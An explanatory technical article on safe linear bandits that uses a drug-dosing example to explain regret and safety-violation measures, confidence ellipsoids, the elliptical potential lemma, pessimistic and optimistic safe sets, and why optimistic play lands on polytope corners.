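# Safe linear bandits: exploring under unknown constraints with confidence sets and the corners of polytopes

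## What is a safe linear bandit, and how is its safety measured?

A safe linear bandit is a mathematical model of learning by trial and error under limits that the learner does not fully know. In each of T rounds, an agent picks a vector, such as the doses of several drugs. It then receives noisy measurements of how much good the choice did and where it stood relative to each limit. Over many rounds, the agent should settle near the best choice that respects the limits and do little harm along the way.

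The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang name for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown average payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. The gambler must balance playing the machine that looks best so far (exploitation), which may mean never finding a better one, against continuing to try them all (exploration), which wastes money on bad machines. Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013), in *Bandits with Knapsacks*, say that bandit models exist to capture this tension. Playing a machine does not change it, so a bandit is simpler than problems in which actions alter the state of the world.

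When machines are unrelated, playing one gives no information about the others, so the approach fails when there are infinitely many possible actions. The linear bandit avoids this problem. In the version that *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) extends, every action is a vector, and its average reward is the dot product of that vector with one unknown vector shared by all actions. If the unknown vector has d entries, the learner has only d numbers to learn, and trying one action gives information about many others.

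As a hypothetical running example, suppose a clinic treats a long sequence of patients, one per round, with a mixture of d drugs. The action x_t lists the doses for patient t, and the unknown vector θ gives each drug's benefit per unit. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) uses almost the same example. It also quotes a 2015 remark that nobody had yet applied the bandit model to an actual clinical trial, and suggests that safety guarantees for each patient might help to change that.

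### The linear programme behind the problem

If the clinic knew everything, it would have no learning to do. It would solve a linear programme, meaning the maximisation of a linear quantity under linear limits:

maximise ⟨θ, x⟩ subject to Ax ≤ α and Bx ≤ β.

Here ⟨θ, x⟩ is the dot product θ1x1 + … + θdxd, the average benefit of the mixture x. Row a_i of the matrix A lists how much one unit of each drug adds to side effect i, and α_i is the highest acceptable level of that side effect. The clinic knows the limits Bx ≤ β in advance. They rule out negative doses and cap the dose of each drug. In *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024), the agent knows α, B and β but not θ or A. The feasible set S contains the actions that satisfy every limit, known and unknown, and x* is the best action in S.

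After giving the doses x_t, the clinic observes

- a reward reading, ⟨θ, x_t⟩ plus noise;
- for each unknown limit i, a side-effect reading, ⟨a_i, x_t⟩ plus noise.

The learner gets no direct information about mixtures it did not give. The standard assumption is that the noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that it averages to zero whatever happened before, and that large errors are at least as rare as under a bell curve of some fixed width. Any bounded noise with zero average qualifies. Errors therefore average out at a predictable rate. With noise of width 1, the mean of n readings of the same quantity is typically off by about 1/√n, so the error is about 0.1 after 100 readings and 0.05 after 400. Gangrade and colleagues also scale the problem so that θ, the rows of A and all permitted actions have length at most 1.

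The limits apply to the average side effect ⟨a_i, x_t⟩, not to the reading from one patient. An action can therefore count as safe even when individual noisy measurements exceed the threshold, as Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026) note in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*. If the side effect either happens or doesn't, its average is its probability, which is a natural thing to limit. A limit on the average protects patients less when higher doses also make outcomes more variable. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) point out in *Safety by Design* that a dose with an acceptable average can then still produce a catastrophic individual outcome, so they instead require each individual outcome to stay under the limit with a chosen probability. Most work on safe linear bandits uses the average, as do the measures of safety defined below.

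### Corners, and an example with two drugs

A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities, such as a polygon in two dimensions or a cube in three. A constraint is active at a point if it holds there with equality, which means the point lies on the boundary set by that constraint. An extreme point, or corner, is a point of the region that does not lie strictly between two other points of the region. In d dimensions, a corner of a polytope is a feasible point where d independent constraints are active, so in the plane it is a point where two edges meet.

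Gangrade and colleagues work through a small example, which translates into doses as follows:

maximise x1 + 2x2
subject to x2 ≤ 1/2 (unknown), and x1 ≥ x2, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≥ 0 (known).

The second drug does twice as much good per unit as the first, but it causes a side effect whose level equals its dose. The clinic knows that the dose of the first drug can be at most 1 and that the dose of the second can't exceed the dose of the first. The side-effect constraint is unknown in the sense that the clinic knows the acceptable level, 1/2, but not the coefficients (0, 1), which are the amounts that a unit of each drug adds to the side effect.

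The feasible set has four corners: (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2). Their benefits are 0, 1, 2 and 3/2, so the optimum is x* = (1, 1/2), with value 2. A clinic that ignored the side effect would choose from the whole triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). It would pick (1, 1), which has benefit 3 but twice the acceptable level of side effect.

### Why only the bad rounds count

Gangrade and colleagues score an agent with two sums over the T rounds. The efficacy regret adds up the benefit that patients missed:

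E_T = Σ_t max(0, ⟨θ, x*⟩ − ⟨θ, x_t⟩).

The safety violation adds up, for each patient, the largest excess over any limit:

S_T = Σ_t max(0, max_i (⟨a_i, x_t⟩ − α_i)).

(The number S_T is distinct from the set S.) The "max(0, …)" matters because it prevents any round from lowering either sum. In the two-drug example, a patient who gets (1, 1) adds 1/2 to S_T and nothing to E_T, while a patient who gets (1, 0) adds 1 to E_T and nothing to S_T.

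Without the positive parts, errors in opposite directions would cancel. Suppose the clinic alternates, giving (1, 1) to one patient and (1, 0) to the next. The average dose is (1, 1/2), the optimum. The dose excesses alternate between +1/2 and −1/2, and the benefit shortfalls between −1 and +1, so after 10,000 patients both running totals are zero, as they would be if every patient had received the optimal dose. But half the patients were overdosed and the other half undertreated. Summing only the positive parts gives S_T = 2,500 for the excesses and E_T = 5,000 for the shortfalls.

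*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) makes the same point with an excess that alternates between +ε and −ε. The signed sum never rises above ε, while the sum of positive parts grows to εT/2. This matters because popular methods that penalize violations with an adjustable weight, updated from past excesses, have guarantees only for the signed sum.

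The two scores are also related, because an agent can beat x* only by breaking a limit. In the example, x1 ≤ 1, so the benefit x1 + 2x2 is at most 2 + 2(x2 − 1/2). Each unit of excess side effect therefore adds at most two units of extra benefit. Pandit and colleagues use a general form of this inequality to turn a bound on positive-part violation into a bound on positive-part regret.

### Budgets and running totals

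Running totals are the right measure for some problems. In bandits with knapsacks, the model of Badanidiyuru and colleagues, each resource has a total budget, and play stops once consumption of any resource exceeds its budget. This model fits a trial with a limited stock of an expensive compound, because a unit saved today can be used tomorrow. It fits side effects less well, because sparing one patient does not offset harm to the next. With total budgets, alternating between actions can be the best policy. Suppose there are three treatments, and each use of a treatment gives a reward of 1 and uses one unit of that treatment's own stock of 100. Sticking to one treatment earns 100 before its stock runs out, while rotating through all three earns 300.

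In a conservative bandit, the safety constraint applies to the running total of reward. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but must, at every point in time, have earned at least 90% of what its current design would have brought in. Their algorithm builds up a reserve by using the current design and draws on it for experiments. If the current design earns 1 per round, each round of it adds 0.1 to the reserve and a round that earns nothing removes 0.9, so nine rounds of the current design make up for one round that earns nothing. Such a loss is tolerable when the reward is revenue. Khezeli and Bitar note that keeping every round above the 90% mark would also satisfy the company's requirement. The converse is false, because the requirement allows an occasional round that earns nothing.

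With budgets and reserves, the actions open to the agent in a given round depend on what it did earlier. In a safe linear bandit the feasible set S is the same for every patient. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, drew this distinction in an early statement of the problem. (Their version differs in a detail: the loss and the limit depend on the same unknown vector, and the agent gets no separate reading of the limit.)

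### Hard and soft enforcement

*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) distinguishes two standards for how small S_T must be. Hard enforcement requires that, with high probability, S_T = 0 for all T. If the allowed chance of failure is fixed in advance at 1%, for example, then with at least 99% probability no patient ever gets an unsafe dose. Soft enforcement requires only that S_T grow more slowly than T, so the average violation per patient shrinks towards zero, though some patients do exceed the limit.

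Hard enforcement needs outside help, and the reason is the first patient. Before any readings arrive, A could be any matrix of the permitted size. Unless some action is safe under all of these matrices, or someone vouches for one, the first dose is a gamble. Pacchiano and colleagues accordingly call knowledge of a safe action "absolutely necessary" when the limit applies from the first round. (Confidence sets, the sets of parameter values still consistent with the data, can enlarge the range of trusted doses later, but they need data to start from.)

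A dose of zero is sometimes an adequate starting point for safe exploration. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, the zero dose is safe by construction, and known bounds on the parameters certify a small interval of doses above it. Gangrade and colleagues give a case where zero is not adequate. Suppose the second drug relieves a side effect of the first, so that the limit is a1x1 − a2x2 ≤ 0, with a1 and a2 positive and unknown. The zero dose meets this limit with no slack, so the agent cannot safely try even tiny doses in an arbitrary direction. Hard methods therefore require a safe action with some slack, called the safety margin, and their regret bounds worsen as the margin shrinks.

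In practice, the safe action would usually be whatever people already do. Khezeli and Bitar suggest using the best combination of treatments known to date. That seems reasonable where such a treatment exists, but Gangrade and colleagues object that finding one takes work that is not counted in the hard-enforcement literature.

Soft enforcement assumes only that S is not empty. Gangrade and colleagues defend it by arguing that a side-effect risk slightly above α causes only slightly more adverse events. This argument is convincing for harms that grow gradually, but much less so for harms that rise sharply past a threshold. S_T counts one excess of 1 the same as a hundred excesses of 0.01, so it does not distinguish the two cases. Gangrade and colleagues note that their analysis also covers other smooth penalties and that they chose the linear one for convenience.

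### What √T and log² T mean

E_T and S_T never decrease, so the guarantees concern how fast they grow. If a sum grows in proportion to T, the agent never learns, and the millionth patient fares as badly, on average, as the early ones. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per round falls towards zero. The two main rates are √T and log² T (the square of the natural logarithm of T).

| Rounds T | √T | √T per round | log² T | log² T per round |
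|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | about 85 | about 0.0085 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | about 191 | about 0.0002 |

At 10,000 rounds, √T and log² T are close, but a hundredfold increase in T multiplies √T by 10 and log² T by only 2.25. Theorems state these rates up to constant factors. O(√T) means at most some constant times √T, Ω(√T) means at least some constant times √T, and a tilde, as in Õ(√T), hides additional logarithmic factors. The constants can matter a lot for realistic numbers of rounds. For example, a bound of 10 log² T is still above √T after a million rounds (about 1,909 against 1,000) and drops below it before ten million.

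The two rates also apply to different settings. Zhang and colleagues prove a worst-case bound: with non-quantum measurements, every method has expected regret of order at least (d − 1)√T on some problem, even without safety limits. The worst problem may change with T, because the hardest problems for longer runs have smaller differences between good and nearly good actions. If the problem instead stays fixed as T grows, and the agent knows the polytope, the best corner beats every inferior corner by at least a fixed gap. Once the agent's errors are smaller than that gap, it can tell the corners apart. Log² T regret is then possible, with a constant that grows as the gap narrows. Gangrade and colleagues study how much of this faster rate remains when the agent must also learn the polytope.

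## How do noisy measurements become a set of actions believed to be safe?

To learn the polytope, the clinic has to estimate each unknown row of the matrix A from side-effect readings and decide how far to trust the estimates. The standard method is to surround each estimate with a confidence set. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) developed this method for linear bandits without unknown limits, and Gangrade and colleagues apply it to the reward vector θ and every unknown row of A. The steps are the same each time, so we can follow one unknown row, a, with readings y_s = ⟨a, x_s⟩ + η_s, where η_s is the noise in round s.

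### The estimate and its error

Ordinary least squares picks the vector whose predictions have the smallest total squared error. When there are fewer patients than drugs, many vectors fit the readings equally well, so the method adds a small penalty on length. The estimate â_t after t rounds is the vector ã that minimises

Σ_{s≤t} (y_s − ⟨ã, x_s⟩)² + ‖ã‖².

The solution is

â_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ_{s≤t} y_s x_s, where V_t = I + Σ_{s≤t} x_s x_sᵀ.

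Here I is the identity matrix, and x xᵀ is the d × d matrix with entries x_j x_k. V_t depends only on the doses given, not on the readings, so θ and all the rows of A share it. Substituting the formula for y_s splits the error into two parts:

â_t − a = V_t⁻¹ N_t − V_t⁻¹ a, where N_t = Σ_{s≤t} η_s x_s.

The first part comes from noise. The second is a bias towards zero, which comes from the penalty and fades as data accumulate.

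The noise part is hard to bound because the clinic's choices depend on earlier noise. If a few unlucky readings make a drug look harmful, the clinic gives less of it and collects less of the data that would correct the mistake. Formulas that assume the doses were fixed in advance therefore don't apply. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list several earlier papers that got this wrong.

### A guarantee for every round at once

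For a positive definite matrix M, write ‖x‖_M for √(xᵀMx), a length that gives some directions more weight than others. If the noise has width 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖N_t‖² ≤ log det V_t + 2 log(1/δ) in all rounds t at once,

where the length on the left uses the weights V_t⁻¹.

The proof amounts to a betting argument. Fix any vector λ, start with a wealth of 1, and after each reading multiply the wealth by exp(η_s⟨λ, x_s⟩ − ½⟨λ, x_s⟩²). Because the noise is sub-Gaussian, this factor averages at most 1 whatever happened before, so the game never favours the gambler. The clinic may choose x_s in any way it likes, provided it does so before seeing η_s. Now average the wealth over vectors λ drawn from a standard bell curve in d dimensions. The integral has a closed form:

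wealth after t rounds = exp(½‖N_t‖²) / √(det V_t), with the same weights as before.

A gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 in a game that is never favourable has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. Setting the wealth below 1/δ and taking logarithms gives the bound. Because δ limits the chance of reaching 1/δ at any point in the game, the bound holds in all rounds together and doesn't need a separate failure probability for each one.

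The bias adds at most 1 to the error, since a has length at most 1. With U unknown limits and one unknown reward vector, the clinic divides δ into U + 1 equal shares. In round t it has data from t − 1 rounds, and the confidence set consists of all vectors ã with

‖ã − â_{t−1}‖ ≤ r_t, where r_t = 1 + √(log det V_{t−1} + 2 log((U + 1)/δ)),

and the length uses the weights V_{t−1}. This set is a solid ellipsoid centred on the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, all U + 1 ellipsoids contain their true vectors in every round. The rest of the theory assumes that this has happened and calls it the confidence event. (Gangrade and colleagues print a radius with 1/2 in place of 2 in front of the logarithm of √det V/δ. The 2011 proof supports only the larger constant, but the difference doesn't affect any of the rates.)

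The radius r_t grows slowly, on the order of √(d log t), because the determinant of V_t is at most (1 + t/d)^d. With two drugs, one unknown limit and δ = 1%, the radius is at most 6.3 after 10,000 rounds and 7.1 after a million. A 2008 bound by Dani, Hayes and Kakade, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues set out to improve, gives about 236 after 10,000 rounds, which makes the confidence set too large to be useful outside proofs.

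Some of the remaining width comes from requiring the guarantee to hold in all rounds. Simpson, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification*, compare this guarantee with one for a single round fixed in advance. If the data cover every direction evenly, the single-round error shrinks like 1/√t and the all-rounds error like √(log t / t). The clinic needs the all-rounds guarantee because it uses the confidence set on every patient.

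### Why rarely tried directions stay uncertain

Written out in full, the condition for ã to belong to the ellipsoid is

Σ_{s<t} ⟨ã − â_{t−1}, x_s⟩² + ‖ã − â_{t−1}‖² ≤ r_t².

The sum compares the predictions of ã with those of the estimate for the doses that patients received. If the two vectors differ only in an untested direction, their predictions for past patients are identical and the sum is zero. Only the weak last term then limits how far apart they can be.

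Suppose the clinic has given 100 patients the same mixture, (0.7, 0.7). The ellipsoid is then an ellipse whose half-width is about r_t/10 in the direction (1, 1), where all the data lie, and r_t in the direction (1, −1), where there are none. The clinic can predict the side effect of an equal mixture quite well but has little idea which drug causes it.

The noise scale expresses this uncertainty for a particular action. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨ã − â_{t−1}, x⟩ is at most the length of ã − â_{t−1} with weights V_{t−1} times the length of x with weights V_{t−1}⁻¹. Write ℓ_t(x) for that second length. Each vector in the ellipsoid then gives x a value within r_t ℓ_t(x) of the estimated value. The true vector is one of them, so every plausible value is within

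ρ_t(x) = 2 r_t ℓ_t(x)

of the truth. The factor 2 covers the worst case, where a plausible vector and the true one lie on opposite sides of the estimate. After the 100 equal mixtures, ℓ_t is about 0.10 for (0.7, 0.7) and 0.71 for (1, 0). A full dose of the first drug alone is thus seven times as uncertain as the mixture, although every patient so far has taken that drug.

### The elliptical potential lemma

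Regret proofs typically bound the loss in round t by ρ_t(x_t), the noise scale of the action played, so they need a limit on the total uncertainty an agent can encounter over T rounds. The elliptical potential lemma provides this limit. It is deterministic and holds for every sequence of actions whose norms are at most 1.

Adding x_t x_tᵀ to V_{t−1} multiplies its determinant by exactly 1 + ℓ_t(x_t)². For a fixed radius, the volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to 1/√(det V), so an action with a large ℓ_t shrinks the ellipsoid a lot. Multiplying over all rounds and taking logarithms gives

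log det V_T = Σ_{t≤T} log(1 + ℓ_t(x_t)²).

Each ℓ_t(x_t)² is at most 1, because V_{t−1} is at least the identity. For z between 0 and 1, z ≤ 2 log(1 + z). Therefore

Σ_{t≤T} ℓ_t(x_t)² ≤ 2 log det V_T ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d).

With two drugs and 10,000 patients, the right-hand side is about 34, so at most 136 patients can receive a dose with ℓ_t above 1/2, however the clinic chooses the doses. The number is limited because trying an uncertain dose makes it less uncertain.

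Later proofs need bounds on two sums. The squared radius r_T² is of order d log T, so the first sum, Σρ_t(x_t)², is of order d² log² T. A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the other, giving Σρ_t(x_t) ≤ √(T Σρ_t(x_t)²), which is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors. The constants are fairly large. In the two-drug case with δ = 1%, the bound on Σρ_t(x_t) is about 7,300 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.73 per patient, which is nearly uninformative when benefits are at most 1. After a million rounds, it is about 0.10 per patient.

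The argument was used in regression before bandit theory, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace it to work from 1979 and 1982. Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020) give a new proof in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*. Without the identity matrix in V_t, the first ℓ_t could be very large. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) contains a version of the argument that allows a starting matrix close to zero.

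The lemma only limits uncertainty about the actions the agent plays. An agent that repeats one mediocre dose forever satisfies the lemma but never learns about the other doses, so low regret also requires a good rule for choosing actions.

### Two sets of actions

The clinic can now use its uncertainty about A to judge doses in two natural ways, both of which keep to the known limits Bx ≤ β.

- The pessimistic set contains the actions that satisfy Ãx ≤ α for every matrix Ã in the confidence set.
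- The optimistic set contains the actions that satisfy Ãx ≤ α for at least one such matrix.

On the confidence event, the pessimistic set lies inside the feasible set S, and S lies inside the optimistic set. This follows because the true matrix A is in the confidence set. An action that is safe under every matrix in the confidence set is safe under A, so it belongs to S. Any action in S is safe under at least one matrix in the confidence set, namely A, so it belongs to the optimistic set. Since this holds in all rounds at once, the clinic can keep using any dose that was ever in the pessimistic set, even if later noise moves the ellipsoid and the current pessimistic set no longer includes that dose.

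Neither definition requires checking infinitely many matrices. Over an ellipsoid, the largest value of ⟨ã, x⟩ is the estimate plus r_t ℓ_t(x), and the smallest is the estimate minus the same amount. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, accordingly write the two sets, for a single limit, as

pessimistic: ⟨â_{t−1}, x⟩ + r_t ℓ_t(x) ≤ α,
optimistic: ⟨â_{t−1}, x⟩ − r_t ℓ_t(x) ≤ α.

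With several unknown limits, an action has to pass the relevant test for each. Hutchinson and colleagues also use the fact that, even without data, any action of length at most α is known to be safe if a has length at most 1. Early on, this certifies more actions as safe than the pessimistic formula, because the radius r_t is always above 1.

### Their shapes

The left-hand side of the pessimistic test is convex because it is a linear function plus a length. This makes the pessimistic set convex, so any mixture of two doses in the set is also in it. The set's boundary is curved because the set is the intersection of infinitely many polytopes, one for each plausible matrix. This kind of test is called a second-order cone constraint, and Gangrade and Saligrama count one for each unknown limit.

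The optimistic test subtracts the length. The optimistic set is a union of polytopes, again one for each plausible matrix, so it need not be convex. With a single unknown limit, the test excludes a convex region, so the optimistic set looks like the known region with a rounded piece removed.

To see the difference, suppose the estimate is (0, 1) and the limit is 1/2, so the estimated constraint is x2 ≤ 1/2. The confidence set is a disc of radius 0.2 around the estimate, and x1 ranges from −1 to 1, as it might if it measured the departure from a standard dose.

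| x1 | Largest x2 in the pessimistic set | Largest x2 in the optimistic set |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.292 | 0.750 |
| 0 | 0.417 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.292 | 0.750 |

The actions (−1, 0.75) and (1, 0.75) are both in the optimistic set, but their midpoint (0, 0.75) is not, so the set is not convex. The plausible vector (−0.16, 0.88) makes (1, 0.75) safe, and the plausible vector (0.16, 0.88) makes (−1, 0.75) safe, but no single plausible vector makes both actions safe. This non-convexity makes optimising over the optimistic set much harder computationally than optimising over the pessimistic set.

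### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose the true constraint is 0.5x ≤ 0.25, with x between 0 and 1, so the largest safe dose is 0.5. The clinic knows the limit 0.25 but not the coefficient 0.5. So far it has given every patient a dose of 0.4, perhaps because that is the existing treatment. We fix the confidence radius at 2 and assume the noise has averaged out exactly.

After n measurements, V = 1 + 0.16n. The length penalty pulls the estimate slightly below 0.5, to 0.5(V − 1)/V, and the plausible coefficients lie within 2/√V of this estimate. The pessimistic set ends at 0.25 divided by the largest plausible coefficient, and the optimistic set ends at 0.25 divided by the smallest.

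| Measurements | V | Estimate | Plausible coefficients | Pessimistic set ends at | Optimistic set ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 65 | 0.492 | 0.244 to 0.740 | 0.34 | 1 (whole interval) |
| 10,000 | 1,601 | 0.4997 | 0.450 to 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.556 |

After 400 measurements, the data don't exclude any dose, since a coefficient of 0.244 is still plausible and would make even x = 1 safe. They also don't certify 0.4, the dose every patient received, because its side effect is estimated at about 0.2 but could plausibly be as high as 0.296. That dose enters the pessimistic set only after roughly 1,540 measurements at 0.4. Until then, the clinic has to rely on its original reason for thinking 0.4 was safe.

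After 10,000 measurements both ends are close to 0.5, and from there the gaps shrink roughly like 1/√n. The fixed radius is a simplification, but not an unrealistic one. For noise of width R, the square root in r_t is multiplied by R. With R = 0.26 and δ = 5%, the radius is 1.88 after 400 measurements and 2.00 after 10,000.

### Tighter radii in recent work

The 2011 radius adds a bound on the bias to a bound on the noise, as if both errors always pointed in the same direction. Simpson and colleagues avoid this by carrying the bias through the betting argument together with the noise. In the scaling used here, their radius is

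√(1 + log det V_{t−1} + 2 log((U + 1)/δ)),

so the 1 moves inside the square root. The new radius is never larger than the old one, and the improvement is at most a factor of √2, which occurs when the two errors have equal bounds. In the two-drug case after 10,000 rounds, the radius falls from 6.3 to 5.4. In the one-dimensional example the two bounds happen to be nearly equal, so the radius drops from 2.00 to 1.41. The pessimistic set then ends near 0.467 instead of 0.455, and the optimistic set near 0.538 instead of 0.556.

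Simpson and colleagues tested both radii on 10,000 simulated data sets of 20 measurements each, with inputs that depended on earlier noise. Both failed less often than the permitted δ, and the new one was much less conservative. *Gray-Box Optimization using Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty* (Baumgärtner, Simpson and Diehl, June 2026) used the new radius to improve the regret bound for ordinary linear bandits. The gain is at most a factor of √2, which can't change how regret depends on T or d, but a safe linear bandit could adopt the new radius without changing anything else. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) builds ellipsoids that hold in all rounds under other noise assumptions.

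Larger gains are possible when the unknown quantities are related. In a simulated heat-transfer problem, two physical constants determined how five temperatures changed. Simpson and colleagues estimated the two constants directly and got error bounds about a hundred times smaller than those of a method that treated the 35 entries of the model's matrices as unrelated. The usual safe linear bandit estimates each row of A separately. If several side effects depend on the same few biological quantities, a clinic would probably gain far more by building this into its model than by using a better confidence radius.

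## Why does optimistic play land on corners when the constraints are known?

Suppose for now that the clinic knows the side-effect matrix A, and therefore the whole feasible set S. It only has to learn the benefit vector θ. It never has to give an unsafe dose, so S_T is zero and only the efficacy regret E_T matters. Regret of log² T is possible here because an optimistic clinic only gives doses at corners of S.

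### A linear function peaks at a corner

Take any point x of a polytope that is not a corner. Fewer than d independent constraints are active at x, so some direction v runs along all of them, and moving either way along v keeps them active. The polytope is bounded, so each move eventually reaches a new constraint. Call the two stopping points u and w.

Since x lies between u and w, a linear function's value at x is a weighted average of its values at u and w. So at least one of the two is as good as x, and we move there. The new constraint is independent of the old ones, because moving along v changed its value but not theirs. After at most d such moves, d independent constraints are active, and we are at a corner at least as good as x. A polytope has finitely many corners, so the best of them is optimal over the whole polytope.

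In the two-drug example with benefit x1 + 2x2, the corners are as follows.

| Corner | Active limits | Benefit | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x2 ≥ 0, x1 ≥ x2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | x2 ≥ 0, x1 ≤ 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1/2) | x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | x1 ≥ x2, x2 ≤ 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |

Write Δ for the gap between the best corner and the next best, here 1/2.

The best corner is also insensitive to errors in θ. In the example, (1, 1/2) is optimal for every benefit vector with two positive entries. The clinic could believe that the second drug does 0.1 units of good per dose, or 20, and still choose the right mixture. In general, if the estimated benefit of every corner is within Δ/2 of the truth, the corner with the highest estimated benefit is the best one.

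*Algorithms for Linear Bandits on Polyhedral Sets* (Hanawal, Leshem and Saligrama, 2015) builds a simple method on this fact. In cycle c, the method plays each of d fixed test actions 2c + 1 times. It then plays the corner that looks best, for a number of rounds that grows faster than exponentially in c. Once the estimation error is below the threshold, only the tests add regret. The total regret is of order d log^{1+ε} T, where the user can pick any small ε > 0.

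### The optimistic index

Always giving the dose that looks best, without any tests, can fail badly. Suppose a clinic has given 98 patients the first drug alone, with an average benefit of 1, and one patient the mixture (1, 1/2). The mixture's true benefit is 2, but noise of width 1 led to a reading of 0.8. The least-squares estimate of θ is then about (0.99, −0.08), so the second drug looks slightly harmful. The clinic goes back to the first drug alone, and because those readings give almost no information about the second, it may never try the mixture again.

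The OFUL algorithm (for "optimism in the face of uncertainty") of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoids this trap. In each round it searches over all doses x in S and all benefit vectors θ̃ in the confidence set, and picks the pair with the largest ⟨θ̃, x⟩. For a given dose, the largest plausible benefit is

index_t(x) = ⟨θ̂_{t−1}, x⟩ + r_t ℓ_t(x),

where θ̂_{t−1} is the estimate, r_t is the confidence radius and ℓ_t(x) is the length of x with weights V_{t−1}⁻¹. The first term favours doses that look good and the second favours doses about which the clinic knows little. In the unlucky clinic, the radius is about 6 at δ = 1% (allowing for a benefit vector of length √5).

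| Corner | True benefit | Estimated benefit | Optimistic index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.99 | 1.59 |
| (1, 1/2) | 2 | 0.95 | 3.68 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 3/2 | 0.46 | 3.15 |

OFUL gives the next patient (1, 1/2), which happens to be the optimum.

Listing the corners was enough because the index is convex. Like the left-hand side of the pessimistic test, it is a linear function plus a length, so its value between two points is at most the weighted average of its values at those points. At least one of u and w therefore has an index at least as high as that of x, and the proof above works for the index without change.

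A dose that isn't a corner can almost never tie with the best corner. Along any line that misses the origin, ℓ_t is strictly convex, so an intermediate point can't match the better of the two ends. Along a line through the origin, a tie requires the highest index to be zero. When the confidence set contains θ, the highest index is at least the optimal benefit, which is positive if any safe dose does some good. OFUL then plays a corner in every round.

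Optimistic play lands on corners because its index adds r_t ℓ_t(x). A cautious rule that subtracted this term would have a concave index, which can peak in the interior of a polytope.

### From a gap to log² T

Assume the confidence event, on which θ is in the confidence set in every round. Let θ̃_t be the benefit vector that OFUL picks along with the dose x_t. Then

⟨θ, x*⟩ ≤ ⟨θ̃_t, x_t⟩ ≤ ⟨θ, x_t⟩ + ρ_t(x_t).

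The first inequality holds because OFUL could have picked the pair (θ, x*) and chose one whose predicted benefit was at least as high. The second holds because the noise scale ρ_t(x_t) bounds how far a plausible benefit can be from the true one. Patient t therefore loses at most ρ_t(x_t). *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) gives the intuition that a choice far from optimal must lie in a badly underexplored direction, so making it improves the estimates a lot.

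Now use the corners. A patient who gets an inferior corner loses at least Δ, so ρ_t(x_t) ≥ Δ in that round. The ratio ρ_t(x_t)/Δ is then at least 1, and multiplying the bound on the loss by it gives a loss of at most ρ_t(x_t)²/Δ. Patients who get x* lose nothing. Adding up,

E_T ≤ (1/Δ) Σ_{t≤T} ρ_t(x_t)²,

and by the elliptical potential lemma the right-hand side is of order d² log² T/Δ.

The gap separates x* from the other corners, but not from every other safe dose. For example, the mixture (1, 0.499) is safe and loses only 0.002. The argument still works because OFUL never plays such a point.

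### How large the saving is

Without the gap, the same inequalities give E_T ≤ Σρ_t(x_t), which is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors. To compare the two bounds on the two-drug example, we scale θ and the longest safe dose to length 1, which multiplies all benefits by 2/5 and makes the gap 0.2. With δ = 1% and noise of width 1, the bounds are roughly as follows.

| Rounds T | Bound without the gap | Bound with the gap |
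|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,100 | 25,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 101,000 | 50,800 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,290,000 | 83,700 |

The gap helps only after about 205,000 patients. The figures are upper limits and real regret is probably much lower, but a logarithmic rate still seems to matter mainly for systems that make very many decisions.

With a more careful analysis, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues improve Dani, Hayes and Kakade's bound from order d² log³ T/Δ to order (log² T + d log T + d² log log T)/Δ. The dependence on d improves because most patients get x*, so most of the data are in one direction, and information about the other d − 1 directions comes only from the relatively few patients who get something else.

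No method can avoid a factor of d altogether. Hanawal and colleagues consider a simplex whose corners are the origin and the d unit vectors. Playing a unit vector reveals one entry of θ and nothing about the others, so the problem is the same as a bandit with unrelated arms, and any method that does well on all reward vectors must have regret of at least order d log T.

One could treat the corners of every polytope as separate slot machines. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, note that this gives regret proportional to the number of corners times log T/Δ. It works for shapes with few corners, but a d-dimensional cube has 2^d. If a clinic has 20 drugs and each has its own cap, there are more than a million corners, while the factor d² in the simple OFUL bound is 400. OFUL benefits from the fact that a reading at one corner is informative about others.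 (It must still find the corner with the highest index, which is a computational problem of its own.)

### What goes wrong on a ball

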